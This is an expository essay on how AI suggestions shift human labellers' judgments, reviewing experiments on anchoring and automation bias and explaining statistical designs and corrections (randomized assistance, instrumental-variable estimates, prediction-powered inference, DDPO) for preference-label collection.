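*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports the experiment closest to ordinary labelling work. The three MIT researchers registered their plan in advance. Their raters, all from Prolific, read 200 quotes from small-group conversations held in New York in 2022 about life in the pandemic and vaccination decisions. For each quote, the raters ticked whichever of 20 themes applied, such as the influence of family and friends or a wish to get back to normal. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three ticked it.

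One group worked without help. Three others saw the themes GPT-4 had picked for the same quote, each in a different form. The first saw a line of text headed "Suggested tags:", the second saw the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI:", and the third saw GPT-4's choices already highlighted among the boxes. A fifth group saw text suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. A smaller version of the study used 200 quotes from conversations in Boston and a list of 41 themes. In that version, one group had no help and another saw GPT-4's suggestions as text. Each person worked in only one group.

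The preprint gives the number of raters as 410, but the published abstract gives 350. The lower number fits the design. Seven groups each labelling 200 quotes five times produce 7,000 sets of labels, which would take 350 people at the planned 20 quotes each. The researchers had to reassign some unfinished tasks, which may explain the higher count.

The main result is how many of GPT-4's labels for the New York quotes the raters also chose.

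| Raters who chose the label | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions on screen |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three forms of suggestion. Raters were unanimous most often with pre-highlighting, where all five chose 38% of GPT-4's labels. Llama's suggestions were somewhat less persuasive than GPT-4's, with a majority of raters adopting 65% of them.

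Raters spent 54 seconds on a quote without help, 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions and 91 seconds with Llama's, so they don't seem to have accepted the suggestions to save time. The assisted groups had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, so these figures don't prove that suggestions slow people down. But there is no sign that they saved time, which is one of the reasons to use assisted labelling. The assisted raters reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident in their answers. They did about as well as the unassisted group on test questions with fairly obvious answers, so they had not simply stopped reading.

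### How GPT-4's score rose without any change to GPT-4

Schroeder and colleagues then used the human labels as an answer key to grade the two models, as a developer might. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the AI's labels that people also gave, and recall is the share of people's labels that the AI also gave. With precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

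Suppose people find a theme in 10 quotes, and the AI finds it in 20, including 8 of those 10. The AI's precision is 40%, its recall is 80%, and its F1 score is 0.53. Now suppose people see the AI's labels before deciding and accept 8 more of them. They find the theme in 18 quotes, 16 of which the AI also labelled. Precision rises to 80%, recall to 89% and F1 to 0.84, although the AI's answers have not changed.

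In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 score across the 20 themes was 0.47 against the labels of unassisted raters and 0.79 against the labels of raters who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the researchers graded it against labels made with its own help. The agreement formula predicts this inflation for copied labels, and it appeared here in real data with raters who were free to disagree.

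The scores rose most on some of the themes where GPT-4 and unassisted people had disagreed. On trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. On hopes for life after the pandemic, where it already matched people well, the score was 0.81 both times. A developer who saw only the second set of scores would therefore miss some of the largest disagreements between GPT-4 and unassisted people.

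The suggestions also changed what the conversations appeared to be about. Unassisted raters found only 4 quotes in which someone mentioned basing a health decision on data or research, making this the rarest of three personal motives on the list. Raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19, which tied it for second. A health department reading the assisted labels would conclude that evidence mattered to many more of the speakers than the unassisted labels suggest.

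### Would a disclosure or a second model help?

The two text versions differed only in the words "from AI", which had little effect on what raters did. In both groups, most raters adopted more than 80% of GPT-4's labels. The two groups found the suggestions about equally helpful and took almost exactly the same time. This shows that telling raters they are reading an AI's opinion is not enough to make their judgments independent of it. The source of advice may still matter in other cases, since people who saw the plain heading may have guessed that the suggestions came from a machine.

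If a collector instead used a second model, Llama, to check the assisted labels, it would tend to approve those that had moved towards GPT-4's labels, because the two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with unassisted people. With GPT-4's labels as the answer key, Llama had an average F1 score of 0.62. (The F1 scores for each theme in the paper's appendix average only 0.44, but the precision and recall figures beside them give 0.62, so the listed F1 scores seem to be wrong.)

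Part of this gap may come from noise in the human labels. Individual raters often disagreed about these themes, and Schroeder and colleagues did not test how well one unassisted panel of five matches another. If two such panels agreed no better than 0.6, GPT-4's 0.47 would seem less unusual. Fairly testing whether models share a peculiar view would require that comparison.

The same pattern appears with newer models and the kind of labels used to train reward models. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared three language models with people on pairs of chatbot answers. The models agreed with each other about 80% of the time and with people about 70% of the time. All three also favoured whichever answer came second, even though the order was random and people chose the two positions almost equally often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the second answer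 more than 60% of the time. Human noise can't explain this bias. A rater who checked one chatbot's verdict by pasting the answers into another in the same order could get the same mistake twice.

### Better labels, or only more similar ones?

Schroeder and colleagues had no independent record of which themes were really present, so they can't say whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse. The suggestions may have been useful reminders, since a person with 20 themes to consider will overlook some, and GPT-4 had been told to give a "comprehensive set" of labels. Or they may have anchored the raters, pulling their judgments towards the labels they had already seen. With "Basing decisions on data" on the screen, a passing remark about a news report can start to look like an example of it. Both explanations are plausible, and either would increase agreement with GPT-4, agreement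 between raters and confidence. The community workers who devised the New York themes had also labelled quotes from the conversations, and comparing both groups' labels with theirs might have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

An outside standard can show whether a judgment is right only if people can agree on the standard. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian secondary-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. Each student did the task twice, once with an AI's help and once without, in random order and at least four weeks apart. The researchers chose the images so that the AI would be right on 35 of the 50, according to the labels in the public collection the images came from.

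By those labels, the AI clearly improved the students' accuracy, from 60.4% to 65.3%. But when a radiologist and two trainees graded the same images without seeing the original labels, they placed 23 of the 50 in a doubtful category between healthy and diseased. On the other 27, accuracy measured against the panel's grades rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%. That gain was not statistically significant in the main analysis, although it was in two secondary tests.

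Most of the apparent benefit came from the doubtful images. Seeing the AI's answer raised the students' scores against the original labels by 7.7 percentage points on those images and by 2.5 on the clear ones. The AI had learned from other labels in the same public collection, so it steered the students towards that collection's way of classifying ambiguous X-rays, and the scoring counted this as improvement. The new panel's labels aren't definitive either, because its members often gave different grades when they worked separately. Baltay and colleagues show that the same answers can look like learning or conformity, depending on whose labels are used to score them. A developer runs a similar risk when testing AI assistance against preference labels from the dataset that trained the assistant.

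### What planted mistakes reveal

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by giving raters deliberately wrong suggestions. A rater can't learn the right answer from a wrong suggestion, so if she moves towards it, the advice has made her answer worse. It can be sensible to trust an adviser who is usually right, but the shift shows how much of her own judgment she is giving up.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a well-known experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting ratings to them, but the researchers controlled the suggestions. They made the first ten correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

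| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

If all the mammograms were equally difficult and each radiologist copied a random share of the suggestions, these differences equal the share copied, because copied answers are correct only when the suggestion is, while the radiologist's other answers are equally accurate either way. Under these assumptions, the least experienced radiologists copied about 60% of the suggestions and the most experienced about 37%. Expertise reduced copying a great deal, but the experts still gave up a lot of their own judgment. The figures may be higher than in normal practice, because the run of ten correct suggestions encouraged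 trust and no real patient's care depended on the answers.

The difference in accuracy between judgments made with correct and incorrect AI suggestions combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. To separate the two, researchers also need judgments made without AI. A simulated study of 223 health professionals included this baseline. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy below the unassisted level.

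Training people about AI doesn't remove the effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. They worked through six fictional cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, which about 70% did. Some physicians received error-free suggestions, while others received suggestions with serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted. Those who received the flawed suggestions had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores. Patel, who writes a healthcare newsletter, puts the difference at 14 percentage points, from a score of 84.9% in the error-free group. But he treats the error-free group as if it had worked without AI, when it also had AI suggestions,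 so his figure doesn't measure the effect of AI assistance itself.

How well people judge a suggestion also depends on how easily they can check it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 crowdworkers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure, "according to the AI", and workers had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures, so they knew which were wrong and why. Workers caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by applying the rules about what counts as a company's emissions.

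Many workers probably misunderstood the rules, which may explain that last result better than deference to the AI does. In another table, the AI's figure was right and seeing why required similar technical knowledge, but only 21% of workers accepted it. People who were simply deferring would have accepted it. Because Beck and colleagues had no unassisted group, they can't say how many of the missed errors people would have made without the AI.

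The experiment tested several possible remedies. Offering half the workers a bonus for being in the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong didn't matter either, which suggests that people won't become wary after seeing a few early mistakes. Asking workers to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one made them less likely to reject suggestions, whether right or wrong. Workers' attitudes predicted their results better. Those who had expressed more scepticism about AI in an earlier survey missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions.

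### When people decide before they see the AI's view

Advice has less effect in some experiments where people commit to an answer before seeing it. In the X-ray experiment, each student recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and could then change their own. The students changed 243 of 2,550 diagnoses. Even if every change was towards the AI's answer, they switched on only about 22% of the images where they had first disagreed with it. That is far below the 60% that the mammogram results imply for inexperienced radiologists. The two experiments also differed in their images, their participants and how reliable the AI had seemed at the start, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the timing of the advice.

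The largest trial of AI advice to people who judge others' work also let them decide first. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that gave feedback to reviewers for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading AI conference, and reported the results in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* They randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, the system checked it for vague criticism, misunderstandings and rudeness, and usually sent the reviewer a few comments. It did not see the reviewer's scores or suggest any of its own.

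One reviewer had asked only how a method performed on Llama. After receiving an AI comment that the paper already had results for Llama 2, the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of those selected to receive none. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89. But these pairs came from reviewers who had accepted most of the AI's comments, so the result doesn't measure the average effect of sending comments.

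Reviewers' scores hardly changed. Before authors could reply, 8.1% of reviewers who received feedback edited a score, compared with 7.5% of the others, and the average change in scores did not differ significantly between the groups. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers for which at least one review had been selected for feedback and 30.8% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. An AI can therefore change how people express a judgment without noticeably changing the judgment itself. But the system never offered an opinion on whether a paper was good, so the trial doesn't show whether reviewers would have resisted such an opinion.

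Even experts who can consult an AI may not make much use of it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on written cases, some with a chatbot and some with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, not a significant difference, even though the chatbot alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. These physicians had to decide what to ask and how to use the reply, whereas Schroeder and colleagues' raters saw an answer beside the boxes they had to tick, in exactly the form the task required.

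A more recent trial tested a chatbot that helped prepare for patients' visits to specialists. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. This is good evidence that physicians did not copy the AI's text wholesale, but weaker evidence that its advice did not affect their individual decisions, because a physician can adopt a diagnosis and still write it up in her usual way.

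Preference labelling makes people easy to sway because the chatbot's verdict takes the same form as the rater's answer, she can adopt it with one click, and for many pairs she has no simple way to check it. How much a verdict moves her probably depends on the pair. An invented detail in a summary is like a wrong digit in an emissions table, because she can check it against the post. A choice between two equally accurate answers that differ in tone is more like the doubtful X-rays.

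A collector who wants to offer AI help could have each rater choose first, then show her the chatbot's view and keep both answers. Raters might put less care into a first answer that they could change later. The X-ray students did not seem to do this, since their first answers in the session with AI were right 60.4% of the time by the original labels, the same as in the session without it. Paid raters working through hundreds of pairs might behave differently, and a collector could find out by giving some of them no AI help.

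## How do assisted and unassisted groups let the effect be measured and corrected?

If a data collector randomly assigns some raters to see an AI's verdict and others to work without it, any difference between the two groups' labels beyond chance is due to the verdict. The collector can then measure how far the verdict moved the labels. The collector can also use a modest number of unassisted labels to correct an average, or a trained model, based on many assisted ones.

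### Setting up the comparison

The collector can randomly assign help by rater, by item, or by both. When help is randomized by rater, each person works either with or without it the whole time, as in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*.

The weakness of this design is that raters differ, so a group of 20 may happen to include several who share the AI's tastes. Randomizing by item avoids this, because each rater gets help on a random half of her pairs and her assisted judgments can be compared with her unassisted ones. But a rater who has read fifty of the chatbot's verdicts may start to anticipate the next one, or may open a chatbot of her own when she gets no help.

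A sensible compromise is to assign raters to the two groups randomly and send every pair to both, so that neither group gets easier pairs. Some pairs should also get a second unassisted label, because two people often disagree even without AI. The collector needs to know how often this happens before attributing a disagreement between an assisted and an unassisted rater to the AI.

The assisted and unaided labels for a pair must normally come from different people. Once a rater has read the chatbot's advice that summary B is better because A leaves out the cycling, she can't report what she would have thought without it. If she is asked to ignore the advice, she can only guess whether she would have noticed the omission herself. A rater can supply both labels if she answers before she sees the advice.

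Apart from the help, the two groups should have the same instructions, pay and interface. A collector that forbids outside chatbots should forbid them in both groups, since the Swiss experiments on crowd workers found that asking people not to use chatbots can change the work of those who comply.

For each label, the collector should record the rater, the pair, the randomly assigned group, the AI's verdict, the model and prompt that produced it, and whether the rater saw the verdict before answering. The unassisted group doesn't see the AI's verdicts, but the collector still needs them for that group's pairs to calculate how often its raters agree with the AI. It also makes sense to store the model's full probabilities, because a verdict of "B" can mean that the model put the probability of B at 51% or at 99%. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the full probabilities instead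 of only the top answer can affect how efficiently human labels correct the AI's.

If people choose whether to get AI help, comparing the assisted and unassisted groups doesn't isolate the effect of the help. This problem affects a comparison of ICML's two reviewing policies, because many reviewers were under the policy they preferred. Suppose raters who like chatbots would agree with the AI on 70% of pairs even without help, perhaps because they share its taste for long, orderly answers. If they copy half their labels from the AI, they agree on 85%. If raters who decline the help agree on 62%, the gap is 23 points, but the help caused only 15 of them. ICML could have made a fair comparison among the reviewers who said they would accept either policy, by randomly assigning them to one.

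### From a difference in agreement to a copying rate

Suppose the collector gathers 400 labels from each group. The unassisted raters agree with the AI on 62% of theirs and the assisted raters on 81%, a difference of 19 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.62 × 0.38/400 + 0.81 × 0.19/400) ≈ 3.1 points.

The estimate is 19 points, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus about 6 points (about two standard errors). The estimate doesn't depend on any theory of how raters use suggestions.

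Converting the rise in agreement with the AI into a copying rate requires an assumption, here that raters copy a random share c of the AI's verdicts and judge the rest as they would without help. Agreement without help was 62%, so copying every verdict would raise it by 38 points. The help raised it by 19 points, so c = 0.19/0.38 = 0.5. With this many labels, the 95% interval for c is about 0.37 to 0.61.

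The collector can test the assumption that copying is random if it knows the right answers to some of the pairs. In the worked example, unassisted raters match the AI on 70% of the pairs it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong, and assisted raters match it on 85% and 65%. Assistance therefore raises agreement with the AI by 15 of a possible 30 points on the pairs the AI gets right, and by 35 of a possible 70 on the pairs it gets wrong. Both calculations give a copying rate of 0.5, as they should if copying is random.

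The two calculations give different answers when raters copy selectively. For example, a rater might know the answer to 40% of pairs and copy the AI on the other 60%, where she would otherwise toss a coin. She then matches the AI on every pair it gets right and on 60% of those it gets wrong, which gives copying rates of 1 for the first group and 0.43 for the second. The simple formula gives 0.79, although she copied 60% of her labels. A large disagreement between the two calculations is therefore a reason not to trust a single value of c.

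The margin of 6 points is also correct only if the 400 labels are independent. If 20 raters supply 20 labels each, and some raters tend to side with the AI more than others, each new label from the same person adds less information. Survey statisticians account for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's labels. A correlation of only 0.05 almost doubles the variance and widens the margin from 6 points to about 8.5. It is better to hire more raters and collect fewer labels from each, as far as the cost of training them allows.

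### When some of the unassisted group has help anyway

Suppose 30% of the unassisted raters secretly consult the same AI and respond to it as the assisted raters do. The unassisted group's agreement rises to 0.7 × 62% + 0.3 × 81%, or 67.7%, and the difference between the groups shrinks from 19 points to about 13. A collector who assumed that none of the unassisted raters had used the AI would estimate the copying rate at 0.41 instead of 0.5.

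Medical researchers face the same problem when patients in a trial don't take the drug they were assigned, or obtain it elsewhere, and they call it non-compliance. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, set out what a trial can still establish. They distinguish people by what they would do under each assignment. Compliers have the help only if the lot gives it to them, always-takers have it either way, never-takers refuse it either way, and defiers do the opposite of what they are told. The effect on compliers is

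(difference in outcomes between the groups) / (difference in the share who had help).

In the example, everyone in the assisted group and 30% of the unassisted group see the AI's verdict, so the shares differ by 0.7. Dividing 13.3 by 0.7 recovers the 19 points.

This works only if the assignment is random and affects the labels only by changing who has help. A rater who works carelessly because they resent being left without help would break the second condition. There must also be no defiers, meaning raters who would have help only if assigned to the unassisted group. If "having help" means seeing an AI's opinion on the pair, there are no defiers, because everyone in the assisted group sees one on their screen.

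Even then, the estimate applies only to compliers. The always-takers have an AI's opinion in both groups, so comparing the groups doesn't show how it affects them. A collector worried about hidden assistance would particularly want to know about these people. If they rely on chatbots more than other raters do, the effect of AI help on the whole pool of raters is larger than 19 points.

The collector also has to know the 30% figure, and asking raters would probably give too low a number. Without it, the collector can only set limits on the true difference. If hidden help moves labels towards the AI's verdicts, the true difference is at least the 13 points observed. If unaided raters would agree with the AI at least as often as a coin toss does, it is at most 81 − 50, or 31 points. Under the copying model, c then lies between 0.41 and 0.62, before allowing for sampling error. This range rules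 out both negligible and wholesale copying.

The collector could narrow the range by adding a third group of randomly chosen raters who work without help under supervision, for example in a test centre without phones. Without this group, the collector couldn't tell copied labels from honest agreement. Suppose the supervised raters agree with the AI on 62% of pairs and the unsupervised raters on 67.7%. The extra 5.7 points are 15% of the 38 points between 62% and full agreement, so about 15% of the unsupervised labels are copies. This would fit a group in which 30% of people copy half the time.

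However, measuring a difference of 5.7 points to within 3 points would take about 1,900 labels in each group, and more if each rater supplies many of them. Supervision may also make people more careful, in which case chatbot use would not account for the whole difference.

### Correcting an average

Measuring the effect of AI help doesn't remove it from the labels. A collector that wants to know how often people prefer one model's answers to another's could use only the unaided labels, but it would lose whatever the assisted ones could add. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) describe a way to use both. They start with easily obtained predictions for a large set of items and trusted measurements for a small random sample. The average prediction may be wrong, so they measure the average error on the sample and subtract it from the average prediction.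 Survey statisticians have long used the same method, called the difference estimator.

Angelopoulos and colleagues had a machine's predictions in mind, but the calculation also works if the cheap label comes from an assisted rater. The corrected average is then

(average of the many assisted labels) − (average of assisted minus unaided labels on the random sample).

Suppose 10,000 assisted labels show model X beating model Y on 64% of prompts. The collector draws another 500 prompts at random from the same source and has one person label each prompt with assistance and a different person label it without. X wins 63% of the assisted labels and 55% of the unassisted ones, so assistance appears to raise X's win rate by 8 points. The corrected win rate is 64 − 8, or 56%.

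On average, the estimate matches what unaided raters would have said, however biased the assisted labels are, provided that the 500 prompts are a random sample and that raters produced the assisted labels in the same way in both sets. If the collector instead uses 500 prompts that already have unaided labels, or picks the ones that look hardest, it has to adjust for how it chose them. The estimate doesn't correct any errors that unaided raters would make.

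The corrected estimate is more precise when the two labels for a prompt differ less often. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives exact formulas for yes-or-no labels. If the labels differ on 17% of the 500 prompts, the variance of the gap is 0.17 − 0.08², or about 0.164. Dividing by 500 and adding the much smaller variance from the 10,000 labels gives a standard error of about 1.9 points, compared with 2.2 from the 500 unaided labels alone. If the labels differ on 30% of prompts, the standard error of the corrected estimate rises to 2.5 points. The collector would do better to ignore the 10,000 assisted labels once the labels differ on more than about 24% of prompts.

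Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by letting the data decide how much weight to give the cheap labels. Their estimate is

(unaided average) + λ × (assisted average on the 10,000 − assisted average on the 500).

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, 55 + (64 − 63) = 56%, while setting it to 0 uses only the unaided labels. The best value is the covariance between the two kinds of label divided by the variance of the assisted ones, reduced slightly to allow for the finite size of the larger set. If the labels differ on 17% of prompts, the best λ is about 0.65 and the corrected win rate is 55.6%. If they differ on 30%, λ is about 0.38 and the win rate is 55.4%.

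An older method, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, uses error rates instead. The collector estimates how often assisted raters agree with unaided raters who choose X, and with those who choose Y, then works backwards from the 64% to estimate how often unaided raters would choose X. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples this is less precise than even the plain correction. The table shows the standard errors their formulas give for the example, in percentage points.

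| Labels differ on | Unaided labels only | Plain correction | Tuned correction | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% of prompts | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 30% of prompts | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| 40% of prompts | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 12.4 |

In the top row, the tuned correction makes 500 unaided labels worth about 850. In the bottom row, it makes them worth about 516, so the 10,000 assisted labels add almost nothing.

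Unfortunately, the worked example resembles the bottom row. In it, an unaided rater and one who copies the model half the time disagree on 40% of pairs. Most of this disagreement is ordinary human inconsistency, since two unaided raters would disagree on 42%. The unaided rater disagrees with the model on only 38%, so the model's verdict predicts an unaided person's answer slightly better than an assisted person's label does, and it costs far less. A collector that only wants to estimate the unaided average could have the model label the 10,000 prompts and spend the savings on more unaided labels.

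The method works better when the labels it corrects are accurate. One test in *PPI++* estimated the share of spiral galaxies in more than 1.3 million images. The classifier was so accurate that tuning the correction made almost no difference, and both the tuned and plain versions were much more precise than human labels alone. Another test estimated deforestation in the Amazon. Once a large part of the 1,596 records had trusted labels, the plain correction did worse than using those labels alone, while the tuned version did better than both.

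### What can spoil the correction

Hidden assistance biases the correction if it affects the sample that is meant to be unaided. If 30% of the raters behind the 500 unaided labels secretly use the same help, the measured gap shrinks from 8 points to 5.6, and the corrected win rate comes out at 58.4% instead of 56%. The standard error does not reflect this bias, because it measures only random variation. A collector with a limited budget for supervision should therefore spend it on this sample.

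Labels from the same person can make the result look too precise here too. In *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, Broska and Howes (2026) tested the tuned method on television news, where a face recognition system had identified politicians on screen. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less than 60% of the time because the method treated related observations as unrelated. Their version adds up the errors within each cluster, such as all the labels from one person, and then measures how much these totals vary. Its intervals could reach the intended 95%. Unlike earlier methods for clustered data, it also allows a cluster to mix items that have trusted labels with items that don't.

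The collector should also decide in advance how many unaided labels to buy. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for this number when the number of cheap labels is fixed. In the example, a margin of 3 points would take about 1,060 unaided labels on their own. With the 10,000 assisted labels and a 17% rate of disagreement, about 620 would be enough. A collector who instead keeps buying labels until the result looks convincing can't rely on an ordinary confidence interval, because repeated checking makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals that remain valid whenever the collector stops.

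Removing a well-known bias from an AI judge, such as a preference for long answers, can make the judge worse if no one first checks a sample of unaided human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) gives an example from a collection of machine-written summaries, where people also gave longer summaries higher scores. When the researchers removed the judge's apparent preference for length, its success at finding the best summaries fell from 0.52 to 0.43. Unaided labels would have shown that people shared the preference.

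Knowing the AI's overall error rates isn't always enough either. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), LLM labels of online conversations made it look as if addressing someone as "you" led to escalation, and correcting for the LLM's measured error rates did not remove the false pattern. The correction used a single pair of error rates, which assumes that mistakes are equally common everywhere, but the LLM's mistakes varied with the wording that the researchers wanted to study. The paper recommends spreading the human-labelled sample across the categories that matter to the research question, and basing the final estimate on the human labels.

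### Correcting a trained model

A developer who collects preference labels usually wants a better model, not an average. Xia and colleagues extend the same idea to training. Their main method, Debiased Direct Preference Optimization (DDPO), builds on the techniques that adjust a language model directly on preference data without a separate reward model. Training minimises a loss, a number that is high when the model favours the answers that lost. DDPO calculates the loss on a large set of AI-labelled pairs. On a smaller set with both AI and human labels, it calculates how much the loss changes when the human labels replace the AI's, and corrects the total by that amount:

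corrected loss = (loss on the AI-labelled pairs) − (average of loss with the AI's label minus loss with the human's label).

In the earlier flattery example, if people choose the flattering answer half the time but copied labels favour it 65% of the time, ordinary training teaches a score gap of ln(65/35), or about 0.62, in favour of flattery. With enough human labels, the correction brings the gap back to zero. The developer doesn't need to know that flattery is the problem, as long as the sample includes pairs with a flattering answer. The same formula would apply if assisted labels replaced the AI's, although Xia and colleagues did not test that.

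When the human-labelled answers came from a different model than the AI-labelled ones, DDPO gives more weight to human-labelled pairs that resemble the AI-labelled set. Developers who don't know how likely each model was to write each answer have to estimate these weights, which adds error. They can avoid the problem by drawing the human-labelled pairs at random from the main collection.

The theory assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes human preferences, that a model of the chosen type can represent the best policy, and that the human-labelled pairs cover the kinds of answers that matter. With n human labels, N AI labels and a disagreement rate of ν between them, the main terms in the bound on the trained model's shortfall scale as √(1/N) and √(ν/n). If the AI and people disagree on 10% of pairs, the second term is as small as it would be with ten times as many human labels and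 no AI help. If they disagree on 40%, it is as small as it would be with two and a half times as many. Because the bound is an upper limit on error, it shows how the need for human labels changes with disagreement, but not how many labels a real project needs.

Xia and colleagues also propose DIPO, a method that doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model. It estimates how often people would prefer the new model's answers to the starting model's, and subtracts the AI's estimated bias from that figure. Its error depends partly on the error in the AI's estimate of human preferences multiplied by the error in the estimate of how the answers were generated, so the product is small if either error is very small.

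Most of the experiments used the random label flips described earlier instead of real AI mistakes, and the restored labels served as the human-labelled set. The table shows how often the trained models' answers beat reference answers when the models were set to produce their most predictable output.

| Task and source of the wrong labels | Starting model | Mixed labels, no correction | DDPO | Only correct labels |
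|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random flips | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weaker AI model | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

With random flips, DDPO closed about 90% of the gap between training without correction and training on correct labels. The last row is a better guide to copied labels because its errors came from a real model, Qwen3-1.7B. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, stood in for people, and the two models agreed on 62% of pairs, the same rate as the model and the unaided rater in the worked example. In this test, DDPO closed about 60% of the gap.

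DIPO did worse in a similar test on summaries, where the two labelling models agreed on 78% of pairs. It raised the win rate only from 77.6% to 79.0%, compared with 84.3% for correct labels. A version that gave the trusted labels extra weight reached 82.4%.

These results suggest that the correction helps, but less when mistakes follow a pattern than when they are random. AI models judged all the summaries and dialogues in these tests, and in the last row of the table the judge was the same model that had supplied the "human" labels. None of the experiments used labels from people with AI help. Xia and colleagues also assume that the human comparisons are independent of each other, and leave relaxing that assumption to future work. Raters who secretly consult the same chatbot would violate it, and their supposedly human labels would repeat the bias the method is meant to remove.

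All of these methods correct averages and the models fitted to them, but not individual labels. The corrected win rate of 56% doesn't show which of the 10,000 assisted labels the AI changed, and it may not hold for a particular topic. If the 500 unaided labels are spread evenly over 20 topics, each topic has only 25, and its unaided win rate has a standard error of about 10 points. If a collector needs an unaided judgment of a particular pair, perhaps to use it as a gold question or to decide whether an answer is harmful, the collector has to ask someone who hasn't seen the AI's verdict.

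## Is independence worth more than accuracy?

A collector who pays to keep some raters away from chatbots appears to get worse labels. In the worked example, the chatbot is right about 80% of pairs and the unaided rater about 70%.

### When the copied label is better

Someone who can't consult the model and needs one label per pair is better off with the copied label, which is right on ten more pairs in every hundred.

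The case for accuracy has some force even for a developer who can query the model. Suppose he has to choose between two summaries, using the model's verdict and a single unaided label. When the two disagree, the model is right 63% of the time, so he should follow it on every pair. He will then be right 80% of the time, the same as if the rater had copied the model's verdict. The 0.077 bits of information her label adds should change only how sure he is of his choice.

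But if two unaided raters both contradict the model, the model is right only 42% of the time, so the developer should side with them. The table shows how often he would choose correctly if everyone's errors were independent.

| Basis for the choice | Right |
|---|---|
| One unaided label | 70% |
| One copied label, or the model alone | 80% |
| Five copied labels | 80% |
| Majority of five unaided labels | 84% |
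| The model's verdict and two unaided labels | 83% |
| The model's verdict and five unaided labels | 88% |

Real raters share some errors with each other and with the model, so the gains would be smaller in practice. But even a single unaided label helps a developer find the model's mistakes, since he can start by checking where the rater and the model disagree.

Accuracy matters most when someone will act on each label without consulting a model, for example to remove a toxic comment or file a document. Independence matters when labels are used to check a model or supplement its output, as in testing a model, validating an AI judge or pooling the votes of several raters. Training falls in between, because AI labels alone can train a good model but can't correct the preferences the AI already has.

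Two equally accurate labels can also differ greatly in value. Suppose a rater with AI help is right on 90% of the pairs the model gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. She is right 80% of the time overall, the same as a rater who copies all the model's verdicts. But her label adds 0.065 bits of information to the model's verdict, while the copier's adds none. Overall accuracy doesn't show how often each rater is right when the model is wrong, which is where this difference comes from.

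### When people can't judge without help

A rater who is right 70% of the time provides useful information, but on harder questions she may do little better than chance. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people on Prolific two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People working alone got 55% right. A label with that accuracy provides less than 0.01 bits of information about the correct answer, so protecting it from AI influence preserves almost no information.

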